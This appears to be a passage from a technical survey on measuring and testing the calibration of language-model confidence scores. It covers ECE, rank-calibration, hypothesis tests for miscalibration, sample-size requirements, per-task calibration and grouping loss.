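Gemini 3 Pro's winning score is five points below what it would have earned by claiming complete certainty every time, which would have given it an ECE of 0.155. A constant confidence of 84.5 would have been perfectly calibrated but would have lowered its score by more than 2,000 points. Llama-4-Scout would have scored below zero even with a perfectly calibrated constant confidence, so its negative total is not evidence of overconfidence. Gemini's total doesn't show that it was badly calibrated either. The totals mostly reflect how many questions each model got right. A Brier score or an ECE, which can be calculated from the same stated confidences, would be more informative.

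A system can also get a better ECE by misstating its confidence. Suppose many questions each have a different chance of being answered correctly, all between 1/3 and 2/3 and averaging 1/2. A system that states each chance exactly never repeats a value, so if every value forms its own group, each gap is the distance from the stated chance to 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. A system that states 0.5 every time has an ECE close to 0. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) uses a case like this to argue that ECE can rank an uninformative system above a perfectly honest one. The paper finds a similar weakness in smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration, and constructs a measure that avoids it.

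*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a much smaller change, squaring the binned gaps, is enough in some settings. It removes the incentive to misstate confidence as long as the bins don't depend on the outcomes. But applying such a measure only to the confidence in the chosen option of a multiple-choice question brings the incentive back. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that when predictions are made one after another and earlier outcomes are already known, no measure can remove the incentive completely and still meet the basic requirements of a calibration measure.

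### Rank-calibration

All these measures need values between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues wanted one that also works on raw uncertainty scores, so they compared ranks. Let $r(u) = E[Y \mid U = u]$ be the average outcome among answers with uncertainty $u$. A score $U$ is rank-calibrated if, for every $u$,

$$P(U \le u) = P\big(r(U) \ge r(u)\big)$$

If an answer is among the 10% least uncertain, for example, its expected outcome should be among the top 10%. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average difference between the two sides, where $U'$ is the score of another randomly chosen answer:

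$$\text{RCE} = E_U\Big[\,\big|P_{U'}\big(r(U') \ge r(U)\big) - P_{U'}(U' \le U)\big|\,\Big]$$

To estimate it, Huang and colleagues sort the answers into bins of equal size and compare each bin with the others. For the example with four values, the calculation is:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Other bins with less uncertainty | Other bins with higher accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.72 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
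| 0.86 | 0.84 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.78 | 0.60 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The average difference is 0.5, while a perfect order would give 0.

RCE ignores the size of the differences in accuracy. If the four accuracies were 0.742, 0.744, 0.740 and 0.743, RCE would still be 0.5, even though the bins would be almost equally accurate. A score whose bins have accuracies of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 in the right order has an RCE of 0, but its AUROC is close to 0.5. A low RCE therefore doesn't mean a score is good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed the statistical behaviour of the estimate in depth.

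In their experiments, which uncertainty score had the lowest RCE depended on the dataset. They graded answers from Llama-2-7b-chat with ROUGE-L. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the RCE was 0.035 for the degree score and 0.211 for negative log-likelihood. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, it was 0.179 for the degree score and 0.053 for negative log-likelihood.

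Huang and colleagues proved that a confidence value can have any combination of RCE and ECE greater than 0 and up to 0.5, so a low RCE is compatible with either a low or a high ECE. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong outcomes, a strictly decreasing map can turn an uncertainty score into calibrated confidence values if and only if the score is rank-calibrated.

A score is rank-calibrated exactly when some strictly decreasing map turns it into calibrated confidence values. If the score is rank-calibrated, accuracy $r(u)$ falls strictly as uncertainty $u$ rises, so $r$ itself can serve as the map. Answers given confidence $r(u)$ are then right with exactly that frequency. Conversely, if a strictly decreasing map $g$ produces calibrated values, each score gets a different confidence, so the accuracy at score $u$ must equal $g(u)$. Accuracy therefore falls strictly as $u$ rises, which makes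 the score rank-calibrated.

In the example with four values, accuracy goes from 0.72 to 0.84, then to 0.60 and then to 0.80 as uncertainty rises. So no strictly monotone map, including Platt scaling, can calibrate these values exactly, however much data one has.

### Whether a map should keep the order of answers

When a score isn't rank-calibrated, a map from scores to confidence values has to reorder some answers, give some of them the same value, or remain miscalibrated. Vashurin and colleagues prefer centred isotonic regression to histogram binning because binning can reorder answers, which may change the quality of the ranking unpredictably. Huang and colleagues recommend histogram binning for the same ability to reorder answers, and argue that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't improve rank-calibration.

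That argument holds for strictly monotone maps, but plain isotonic regression can also merge groups. The table shows the values that three maps, if fitted to the 100 answers themselves, would give the four groups.

| Map | 0.94 becomes | 0.86 becomes | 0.78 becomes | 0.62 becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, one bin per value | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.184 |
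| Plain isotonic regression | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.191 |
| Base rate | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.192 |

All three have an ECE of 0 on these answers. Isotonic regression loses nearly all the information in the values by merging them. Binning keeps that information by moving the least confident group above the most confident one.

The evidence on histogram binning is mixed. Huang and colleagues applied it to semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-turbo, and it reduced RCE in all 24 combinations of dataset, grading method and sampling temperature that they list. On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, with answers graded by METEOR, a measure of word overlap, RCE fell from 0.209 to 0.047. But Vashurin and colleagues found that binning improved some rankings and made others much worse.

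Reordering helps if the reversals are real but does harm if they are due to chance. Suppose two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78, and each contains 100 calibration answers. Their observed accuracies will be in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and a binned map will reproduce the error. If the true accuracies are 0.80 and 0.60, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. It is therefore sensible to keep the original order by default when a reversal is small, but a large reversal, such as a P(True) that ranks answers backwards, is worth correcting.

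To test whether the reversals are real or due to chance, one can fit a binned map and an isotonic map to the same calibration set and compare their Brier scores on separate answers. Binning should have the lower score if the reversals are real, because it leaves less variance, but if they are due to chance, its higher calibration error will raise its score.

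## Testing whether a measured gap is more than chance

A measured calibration error is almost always above zero, even if the confidence values are perfectly calibrated. If ten answers each have a calibrated confidence of 0.7, exactly seven will be correct only 27% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) includes any deviation from seven, above or below. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out that ECE measures the size of a gap but not whether chance could have produced it. Checking for chance requires a hypothesis test.

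### How much error chance produces

Suppose a bin holds $n_b$ answers with a true accuracy of $p$, and the confidence is exactly right. The measured gap still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$, and its absolute value averages about 0.80 times that. With $N$ answers in $B$ equally full bins, chance alone therefore gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{N}}$$

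The table shows the result for ten bins with true accuracies near 0.7. The last column gives the value that a perfectly calibrated system would exceed 5% of the time.

| Answers | Average ECE from chance | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.082 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

An ECE of 0.05 on 2,000 answers is strong evidence of miscalibration, but on 200 answers even a perfectly calibrated system would usually get a higher ECE than that. Using 20 bins instead of ten raises the ECE that such a system would get by chance by about 40%. ECEs from test sets of different sizes, or with different numbers of bins, are therefore not directly comparable.

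Squared gaps have the same problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* derives that a perfectly calibrated system with confidence values spread evenly from 0 to 1 will have an average binned squared error of about $B/(6N)$, where $B$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the number of answers. With ten bins and 200 answers, this is about 0.008. Debiased estimators remove this inflation on average, but many calibrated systems will still get a positive value.

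### The null hypothesis and the classical tests

The null hypothesis is that the confidence values are perfectly calibrated. The p-value is the probability that a calibrated system would show a deviation at least as large as the measured one. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05 limits the false alarm rate to 5%. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the system is miscalibrated.

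The classical tests assume that answers are independent and either right or wrong, so an outcome with confidence $c$ has variance $c(1-c)$ under the null hypothesis. Graded outcomes usually vary less, so these tests reject the null hypothesis too rarely unless one estimates the variance from the data.

The simplest test compares the number of correct answers with the sum of the confidence values:

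$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}}$$

Under the null hypothesis, $Z$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The 100 answers from the previous section have 25 at each of the confidence values 0.94, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.62, of which 18, 21, 15 and 20 respectively are correct. The expected number of correct answers is 80 and the actual number is 74. The standard deviation is 3.8, so $Z = -1.57$ and the p-value is 0.12. The test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, because underconfidence at 0.62 offsets much of the overconfidence at the other values.

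Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, compares the Brier score with the value it should have if the confidence values are right. For one answer, the difference is $(c-y)^2 - c(1-c)$, which simplifies to $(y-c)(1-2c)$. This gives

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - c_i)(1-2c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2c_i)^2\,c_i(1-c_i)}}$$

The 100 answers have a Brier score of 0.212, but calibrated values would give 0.146 on average. The result is $Z = 3.19$, with a p-value of 0.001. The factor $1-2c$ gives the most weight to extreme confidence values, where this system is badly overconfident. At a confidence of 0.5 the factor is 0, so the test can't detect any error there. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

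The Hosmer–Lemeshow test prevents cancellation between bins by squaring each bin's deviation. If bin $b$ has $O_b$ correct answers and average confidence $\bar{c}_b$, the statistic is

$$H = \sum_b \frac{(O_b - n_b\bar{c}_b)^2}{n_b\,\bar{c}_b(1-\bar{c}_b)}$$

On new answers, the test compares $H$ with a chi-squared distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. If the confidence values come from a logistic regression fitted to the same answers, the convention is $B-2$. The example gives $H = 29.7$ with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.000006, but the exact p-value is about 0.0001. The chi-squared approximation is inaccurate when a bin is expected to contain very few wrong answers, and the bin at 0.94 is expected to contain only 1.5. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, also criticise the test because its result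 can change with the choice of bins.

A test that goes back to David Cox in 1958 needs no bins. It fits a logistic curve to the outcomes, as Platt scaling does:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Calibrated values need no correction, so the null hypothesis is $\gamma_0 = 0$ and $\gamma_1 = 1$. The test has good power against general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can miss deviations that a logistic curve can't describe.

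### Resampling under the null hypothesis

ECE has no simple formula for its p-value, but one can simulate its distribution when the confidence values are correct. This method, called consistency resampling, works with any measure of calibration error.

The first step is to discard the actual outcomes and draw new ones, making each answer "correct" with a probability equal to its confidence. One then calculates the ECE of the simulated outcomes with the same bins. Here is one such draw for the 100 answers:

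| Confidence | Expected correct | Actually correct | Correct in one simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 23.5 | 18 | 24 |
| 0.86 | 21.5 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.78 | 19.5 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.62 | 15.5 | 20 | 14 |
| ECE | | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The simulated counts differ from the expected counts by 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. These differences total 5 out of 100 answers, so the simulated ECE is 0.05. The p-value is the share of thousands of such simulations in which the ECE is at least as large as the measured one.

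Four confidence values are few enough to calculate the exact distribution that the simulations approximate. The ECE of a calibrated system would average 0.060 here. It would reach 0.11 in 3.6% of datasets and 0.15 in 0.1%. The p-value for the measured ECE of 0.15 is therefore 0.001, so the test rejects calibration.

A bootstrap draws answers with replacement from the dataset and keeps each answer's actual outcome, so it shows how much the measured ECE would vary between samples, not what ECE a calibrated system would get. A bootstrap interval for ECE will practically never include 0, even under perfect calibration, because ECE can't be negative and each resample adds its own noise. For example, with 200 answers in ten bins, a calibrated system has a true error of 0, but its measured ECE averages 0.082 and its bootstrap values average about 0.116.

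Bootstrapping is more useful for comparing two scores. Ma and colleagues found that averaging token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than using only the final answer for every model and dataset, but the bootstrap intervals overlapped in some cases. Overlap alone isn't enough to tell whether a difference is real. Because both scores describe the same answers, it is better to calculate the difference between their ECEs in each resample and form an interval for that difference. If the two scores fill their bins similarly, chance inflates both ECEs by similar amounts, and most of that inflation cancels in the difference.

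### Comparing pairs of answers

Several newer tests rest on a fact about pairs. If two independent answers have the same confidence $c$ and a true accuracy of $a$, then

$$E[(y-c)(y'-c)] = (a-c)^2$$

Each answer's error is its confidence minus 1 if it is right, or minus 0 if it is wrong. For two answers with a confidence of 0.9, the product of their errors is 0.01 if both are right, −0.09 if one is wrong and 0.81 if both are wrong. This product averages 0 if the accuracy is 0.9, and 0.09 if it is 0.6. Averaging it over pairs estimates the squared gap between confidence and accuracy without the inflation that comes from squaring a noisy average. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so each test needs a rule for which pairs to use.

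The kernel test that Widmann and colleagues proposed in 2019 uses every pair and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} k(c_i, c_j)\,(y_i-c_i)(y_j-c_j)$$

The weight $k$ could be a bell curve that falls towards 0 as the two values move apart. Widening the curve uses more pairs but averages over narrow deviations. The test requires resampling because the null distribution has no convenient formula, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. A version that uses only pairs that share no answers needs less computation but has less power. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) offers a quicker alternative for general probabilistic models.

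*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies only neighbours. With $r_{(i)}$ for the difference between outcome and confidence at position $i$, the statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} r_{(i)}\,r_{(i+1)}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2(1-c_i)^2}}$$

The test rejects at the 5% level if $Z$ exceeds 1.645, a threshold based on a large-sample normal approximation. It needs no resampling, but this basic form assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. In the paper's simulations, it had similar power to the full kernel test and ran orders of magnitude faster. A second version guarantees at most 5% false alarms at any sample size, but it is much more conservative. For 200 answers with confidence near 0.7, the average product must exceed 0.024 in the approximate version (a typical gap of 0.16) and 0.069 in the guaranteed one (a typical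 gap of 0.26).

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, multiply pairs within the same bin. Their statistic is the binned squared error minus the part that comes from pairing each answer with itself:

$$T = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b)^2 - \frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{i \in b}(y_i-c_i)^2\right]$$

Without the subtraction, the statistic can be lower on average for a miscalibrated system than for a calibrated one, as Lee and colleagues show by constructing an example.

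They also prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if accuracy may be any continuous function of confidence, however rapidly it varies. Whatever the sample size, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has, in the worst case, at least a 95% chance of missing a calibration error of 0.1, which is no better than rejecting 5% of systems at random.

Detection becomes possible if the gap changes smoothly with confidence. Let $s$ measure the smoothness, where $s = 1$ means that the gap has a limited slope. The smallest root-mean-square error that a test can reliably detect then shrinks in proportion to

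$$N^{-2s/(4s+1)}$$

T-Cal achieves this rate by using about $N^{2/(4s+1)}$ bins, provided the answers are spread fairly evenly over the range of confidence. For $s = 1$, it uses about 8 bins for 200 answers and 20 for 2,000, and halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many answers. The neighbour test is simpler but less sensitive in large samples. It needs 16 times as many answers to halve the detectable error, because its threshold for the squared gap falls only with the square root of $N$.

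Since $s$ is usually unknown, a second version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, using a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Lee and colleagues recommend setting these thresholds by consistency resampling. In simulations with a rapidly alternating gap, T-Cal detected smaller errors as the sample grew, while Cox's test and a test with a fixed number of bins did not improve with more data.

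On image classifiers, the tests sometimes disagreed with a ranking by ECE. One model had an ECE of 1.84% after Platt scaling, and the test didn't reject the hypothesis that it was calibrated. After a different recalibration method, its ECE was lower, at 1.57%, but the test rejected the hypothesis. The difference between these ECEs means little, because chance alone can produce an average ECE of up to about 1.7% with 15 bins and 8,000 test images. The test results aren't directly comparable either, because Lee and colleagues used T-Cal in the first case and binomial tests in the second, where the recalibration method produced only a limited set of values.

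Binomial tests also suit language models that state their confidence in round numbers. One can test directly whether the number of correct answers among those given "90%" confidence is plausible for an accuracy of 0.9.

### How many answers a test needs

To detect a true gap of $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, one needs about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

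answers. For a five-point gap at an accuracy of 0.7, this gives $7.85 \times 0.21/0.0025 \approx 660$. A ten-point gap takes about 165 answers and a two-point gap about 4,100.

Half as many answers would be enough for a 95% margin of error of five points. But a test with that margin would miss a true five-point gap half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

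The figure of 660 applies to a single comparison of average confidence with accuracy. Testing each of ten bins for a five-point gap takes about 1,120 answers per bin, or 11,200 in total, because each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

### Mistakes that invalidate a test

It is a mistake to test a calibration map on the answers used to fit it. On those answers, histogram binning and isotonic regression would always pass a test of ECE (their ECE was 0 in the earlier example), and Platt scaling makes the first $Z$ above exactly 0. Lee and colleagues avoided this by fitting maps to 2,000 images and testing them on 8,000 others. Using the test answers to choose the best of several scores or maps causes a milder form of the same problem.

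Sampling several answers to each question provides less evidence than asking more questions, because a model that is confidently wrong about a question will often be wrong in every sample. If the differences $y-c$ for $m$ answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what the tests assume. With ten answers to each of 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, and the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. A test of average confidence that ignores this correlation would reject a calibrated system about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

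One solution is to add up the differences for each question and treat each total $R_q$ as a single observation, which gives $Z = \sum_q R_q / \sqrt{\sum_q R_q^2}$. Another is to use one answer per question. Huang and colleagues calculate their measure on one draw per question, repeat this for further draws and average the results. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. Several claims from one biography, or several wordings of one question, should not be treated as independent observations either.

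Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. If twenty calibrated tasks each get an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one rejection is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a task's calibration is rejected only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% even if the tests depend on each other, but detecting a five-point gap at an accuracy of 0.7 then takes about 1,250 answers per task instead of 660.

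Holm's method gives slightly more power with the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't small enough. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) tested forecasts of several numbers at once on 18 datasets. For each case, it simulated 50,000 error values under perfect calibration and applied Holm's correction to the p-values. The tests rejected calibration every time.

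A test that doesn't reject is also weak evidence of calibration when the sample is small. With 200 answers and an accuracy of 0.7, the test of average confidence detects a five-point gap only 34% of the time. Lee and colleagues label such results "accept" in their tables, but explain that this means only that there is no significant evidence of miscalibration.

With a million answers, a gap of 0.1 percentage points is more likely than not to be statistically significant, though it would hardly matter to anyone using the values. No fitted map is exactly right, so a test with a large enough sample will reject almost any system.

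### Testing for a gap below a tolerance

It is more useful to test whether the gap is smaller than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. There are two ways to do this, which differ in whether the gap is assumed to be within the tolerance or outside it until the data show otherwise.

In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) keeps acceptable calibration as the null hypothesis but widens it to include small gaps. Valentin tests prediction intervals for numerical forecasts, but the same calculation applies to correct answers. Where only overconfidence is dangerous, Valentin recommends a one-sided test. With a confidence of 0.8 and a tolerance of five points, this test fails only if the number of correct answers is too low for an accuracy of 0.75. The tolerance prevents trivial errors from causing failure in large samples, but a small sample can still pass with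 a large gap. If 33 of 50 answers are correct, accuracy is 14 points below confidence, yet the check passes because an accuracy of 0.75 would produce 33 or fewer correct answers about 10% of the time.

To show that a system is good enough, the null hypothesis should be that the gap is at least $\varepsilon$. Rejecting it is then evidence of adequate calibration. For average confidence, this equivalence test succeeds at the 5% level if

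$$|\bar{c} - \bar{y}| + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} < \varepsilon$$

Suppose average confidence is 0.715, accuracy is 0.70 and the tolerance is 0.05. With 2,000 answers, the left side is $0.015 + 0.017 = 0.032$, so the test succeeds. With 200 answers, it is $0.015 + 0.053 = 0.068$, so the test fails. At this accuracy, a test with 200 answers would fail even if the measured gap were 0. About 720 answers are needed for an 80% chance of success when the true gap is 0.

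This only covers the overall average, where errors can cancel. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead construct a confidence band for accuracy at every level of confidence. They assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so a lower limit on accuracy for any run of answers with neighbouring confidence values also applies to all higher confidence values, and an upper limit also applies to all lower ones. The method calculates binomial limits for all such runs, corrects for the number of runs, and keeps the tightest limits at each point. If the whole band lies within $\varepsilon$ of the diagonal, the data support calibration to that tolerance everywhere.

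The researchers applied the band to predictions of low birth weight for a million births. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three of their models with p-values of essentially 0. For one of them, though, the band contained the diagonal throughout, and at a predicted risk of 5% it put the true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%. The band is cautious, however, and Dimitriadis and colleagues advise using at least 5,000 observations. The assumption can also fail for language models, since scores such as P(True) sometimes rank answers backwards. A strong enough reversal makes the upper and lower limits cross, which reveals the problem.

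*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit for the true calibration error, which ECE estimates. The method fits a curve to one part of the data, measures its average distance from the confidence values on another part, and adds allowances for sampling error and for errors in the curve. It requires a bound on how much accuracy can rise and fall in total, which is 1 if accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The guarantee holds for any sample size, but the allowances can be large. With 1,000 answers for fitting and a curve that rises from 0 to 1, two of them alone add about 0.15 to the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 10,000 answers, they add about 0.05.

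If no such limit on accuracy is credible, Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to each confidence value. Noise of width $h$ ensures that accuracy changes smoothly with the reported confidence, with a slope of at most $1/(2h)$, which allows tighter limits. In their experiments, the noise barely affected the classifiers' performance. The guarantee then applies to the noisy values, so the system must report those.

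## Calibration over all tasks and within each task

A system can pass every test in the last section and still have the wrong confidence on every task. Suppose it answers 100 trivia questions and 100 physics problems, and gives each answer a confidence of 0.7. It gets 90 of the trivia questions and 50 of the physics problems right, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 200 answers is 0. But its confidence is 20 points too low on trivia and 20 points too high on physics. Someone who asks only about physics will find the system overconfident, and collecting more pooled data would not reveal the problem.

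Pooled calibration compares confidence with accuracy over all the answers together, while per-task calibration requires them to match within each task. If both use the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the tasks' ECEs, because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another.

In practice, overconfidence on some tasks is likely to cancel out underconfidence on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that 11 models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so a test set that mixes the two will make calibration look better than it is.

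### The Zuse study

Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, measured the difference for three models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given a document and a question, these models return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The main test had 20,044 questions in 27 European languages, drawn from 11 sources, with tasks such as reading comprehension, sorting banking requests, judging grammar and answering quiz questions.

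The largest model was right 87.5% of the time and had a pooled ECE of 0.016. Imam also calculated the ECE for each source, and the average, weighted by the number of questions, was 0.035. The ECE was 0.091 on a Norwegian quiz, 0.079 on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, and 0.082 on grammar. Average confidence minus accuracy ranged from −0.07 to +0.09 across the sources. All three models were overconfident on the quiz and the exam and underconfident on grammar.

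Part of the increase from 0.016 to 0.035 may be noise, because each source has fewer answers per bin. With 15 bins, chance alone could produce a source-weighted ECE of up to about 0.024, compared with 0.007 for the pooled ECE. But the sources have about 1,800 questions each on average, so chance can hardly explain gaps of seven to nine points in overall accuracy. Imam also reports an average ECE of 0.100 on 14 other datasets, but this is weaker evidence because those datasets had only about 140 questions each, and chance could account for most of that figure.

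A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence on some sources and underconfidence on others. The temperature that Imam fitted on development data reduced the largest model's error on seven of the 11 sources. Temperatures fitted to each source would range from about 0.25 to 2.5. On a question with two options, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.996 at a temperature of 0.25 and 0.64 at 2.5.

Calibration varied much less by language than by task. Two of the sources contain the same questions in 26 of the languages, with 400 questions per language. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and sampling noise alone would produce about 0.014. On the full test, the ECE for a single language reached 0.067, mainly because the languages had different mixes of tasks.

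Other studies have found larger differences between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares eight model families in over 100 languages and reports systematic gaps between English and the rest. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration was worse for languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. Imam's comparison covers two tasks in European languages, so it may not include the languages where the effect is strongest.

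Imam also tested whether a confidence threshold would carry over from one set of questions to another, using two halves of a public English test with 764 questions each. A threshold that kept errors to 5% of accepted answers on the first half gave an error rate of 8.9% on the second. When the threshold was chosen on the second half and applied to the first, the error rate was 2.4%, but the system accepted only 61% of the answers, while a threshold chosen on the first half could have accepted 78%. The largest model was right on 86.0% of one half and 83.2% of the other, so a modest difference in difficulty may have contributed. Choosing the threshold that looks best on one sample also makes its error rate on that sample look too low.

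These results come from the system's developer, whose company sells Zuse. Imam trained almost every version only once, so the exact figures could change with another training run. Imam also used the main test to choose between versions and has not disclosed the training data. The contrast between tasks is more convincing because it appears at all three sizes, but the three models share a design and come from one developer.

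### Which group a probability refers to

Splitting the answers by task raises the question of whether to split them further. Within physics, a model may do worse on calculations than on definitions, and worse still on calculations that involve converting units. Every answer belongs to many such groups, and the share of correct answers depends on the group. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

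A model's accuracy on each of two groups of questions doesn't determine its accuracy on the questions that belong to both. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 medical questions and on 60 of 100 questions that require a calculation, and 20 questions belong to both groups. The model could have got all 20 of these right or all 20 wrong without changing either total, so neither 0.8 nor 0.6 is a reliable confidence for a medical calculation.

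Making the groups as small as possible doesn't solve the problem. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that a single answer to a single question may be either right or wrong, so its probability would be 0 or 1. Calibrated confidence for each answer would then require knowing whether that answer is right. Calibration in every possible group would require the same knowledge, because the wrong answers form a group in which any confidence above 0 is too high.

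Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, consider only groups that someone could recognise before seeing the outcome. They give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts for the first city's two dry days look too high afterwards, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

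### Grouping loss

Confidence can be calibrated on average and still be too high or too low for the questions a particular user asks. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of four answers that all have a confidence of 0.8, but whose true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These chances average 0.8, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a user who only asks questions like the first two would see an accuracy of 0.65, and one who only asks questions like the last two would see 0.95.

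Grouping loss is the average squared difference between the accuracy at a confidence value, $a(C)$, and each answer's own chance of being right, $q$, given everything known about the question. It is one part of the Brier score:

$$\underbrace{E[(C-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E[(C-a(C))^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(a(C)-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

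The last two terms add up to the remaining variance in the earlier decomposition. In the example with trivia and physics, the Brier score is 0.21, of which 0.04 is grouping loss if all answers within a task are equally likely to be correct.

The true value of $q$ is unknown, so researchers estimate grouping loss by comparing groups, which gives a lower limit. For the four answers above, the grouping loss is 0.025. The difference between the first pair and the second accounts for $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ of it, and comparing the pairs leaves out the other 0.0025, which comes from differences within them.

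A map that uses only the score can't reduce grouping loss, because it gives the same confidence to all answers with the same score. It can increase the loss by merging scores that have different accuracies, as isotonic regression often does.

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 30,000 questions about people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of songs. One of its confidence scores measured how rarely new samples contradicted an answer. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth years, this score was close to calibrated overall. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for Indians and Chinese people, and it was better for well-known people than for obscure ones.

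To correct this, Chen and colleagues trained a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups, based on the language model's internal representation of each question. They then fitted an isotonic map to each group. The table shows the results on separate questions about composers.

| Model and score | Map | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence | None | 1.285 | 0.947 | 0.096 |
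| | One isotonic map | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| | One map per group | 0.266 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA-7B, agreement of samples | None | 0.587 | 0.256 | 0.047 |
| | One isotonic map | 0.339 | 0.002 | 0.088 |
| | One map per group | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

A single map removed nearly all the calibration loss but left the grouping loss about the same in one case and nearly doubled it in the other. Some of these Brier scores exceed 1, apparently because Chen and colleagues add the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles every figure. If so, a grouping loss of 0.091 means a group's accuracy typically differs from its confidence by about 21 points, even after calibration. With separate maps, the typical difference is about seven points.

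The improvement was much smaller for birth years and founders. The Brier score for Mistral-7B's stated confidence in its answers about founders fell only from 0.172 to 0.170. Separate maps had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions, where it may be harder to find groups that differ in accuracy.

### Multicalibration and its algorithm

The tree's groups don't overlap, so each question needs only one map. Topics and other properties usually do overlap. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy in every group $g$ from a chosen list, at every confidence value $c$, even if the groups overlap:

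$$E[Y \mid C = c,\; g] = c$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as a standard of fairness. A lender could assign everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that chance matches the community's average repayment rate, the prediction is calibrated for the community but unfair to members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration would also require accurate predictions for these members, if the lender can identify them from the data.

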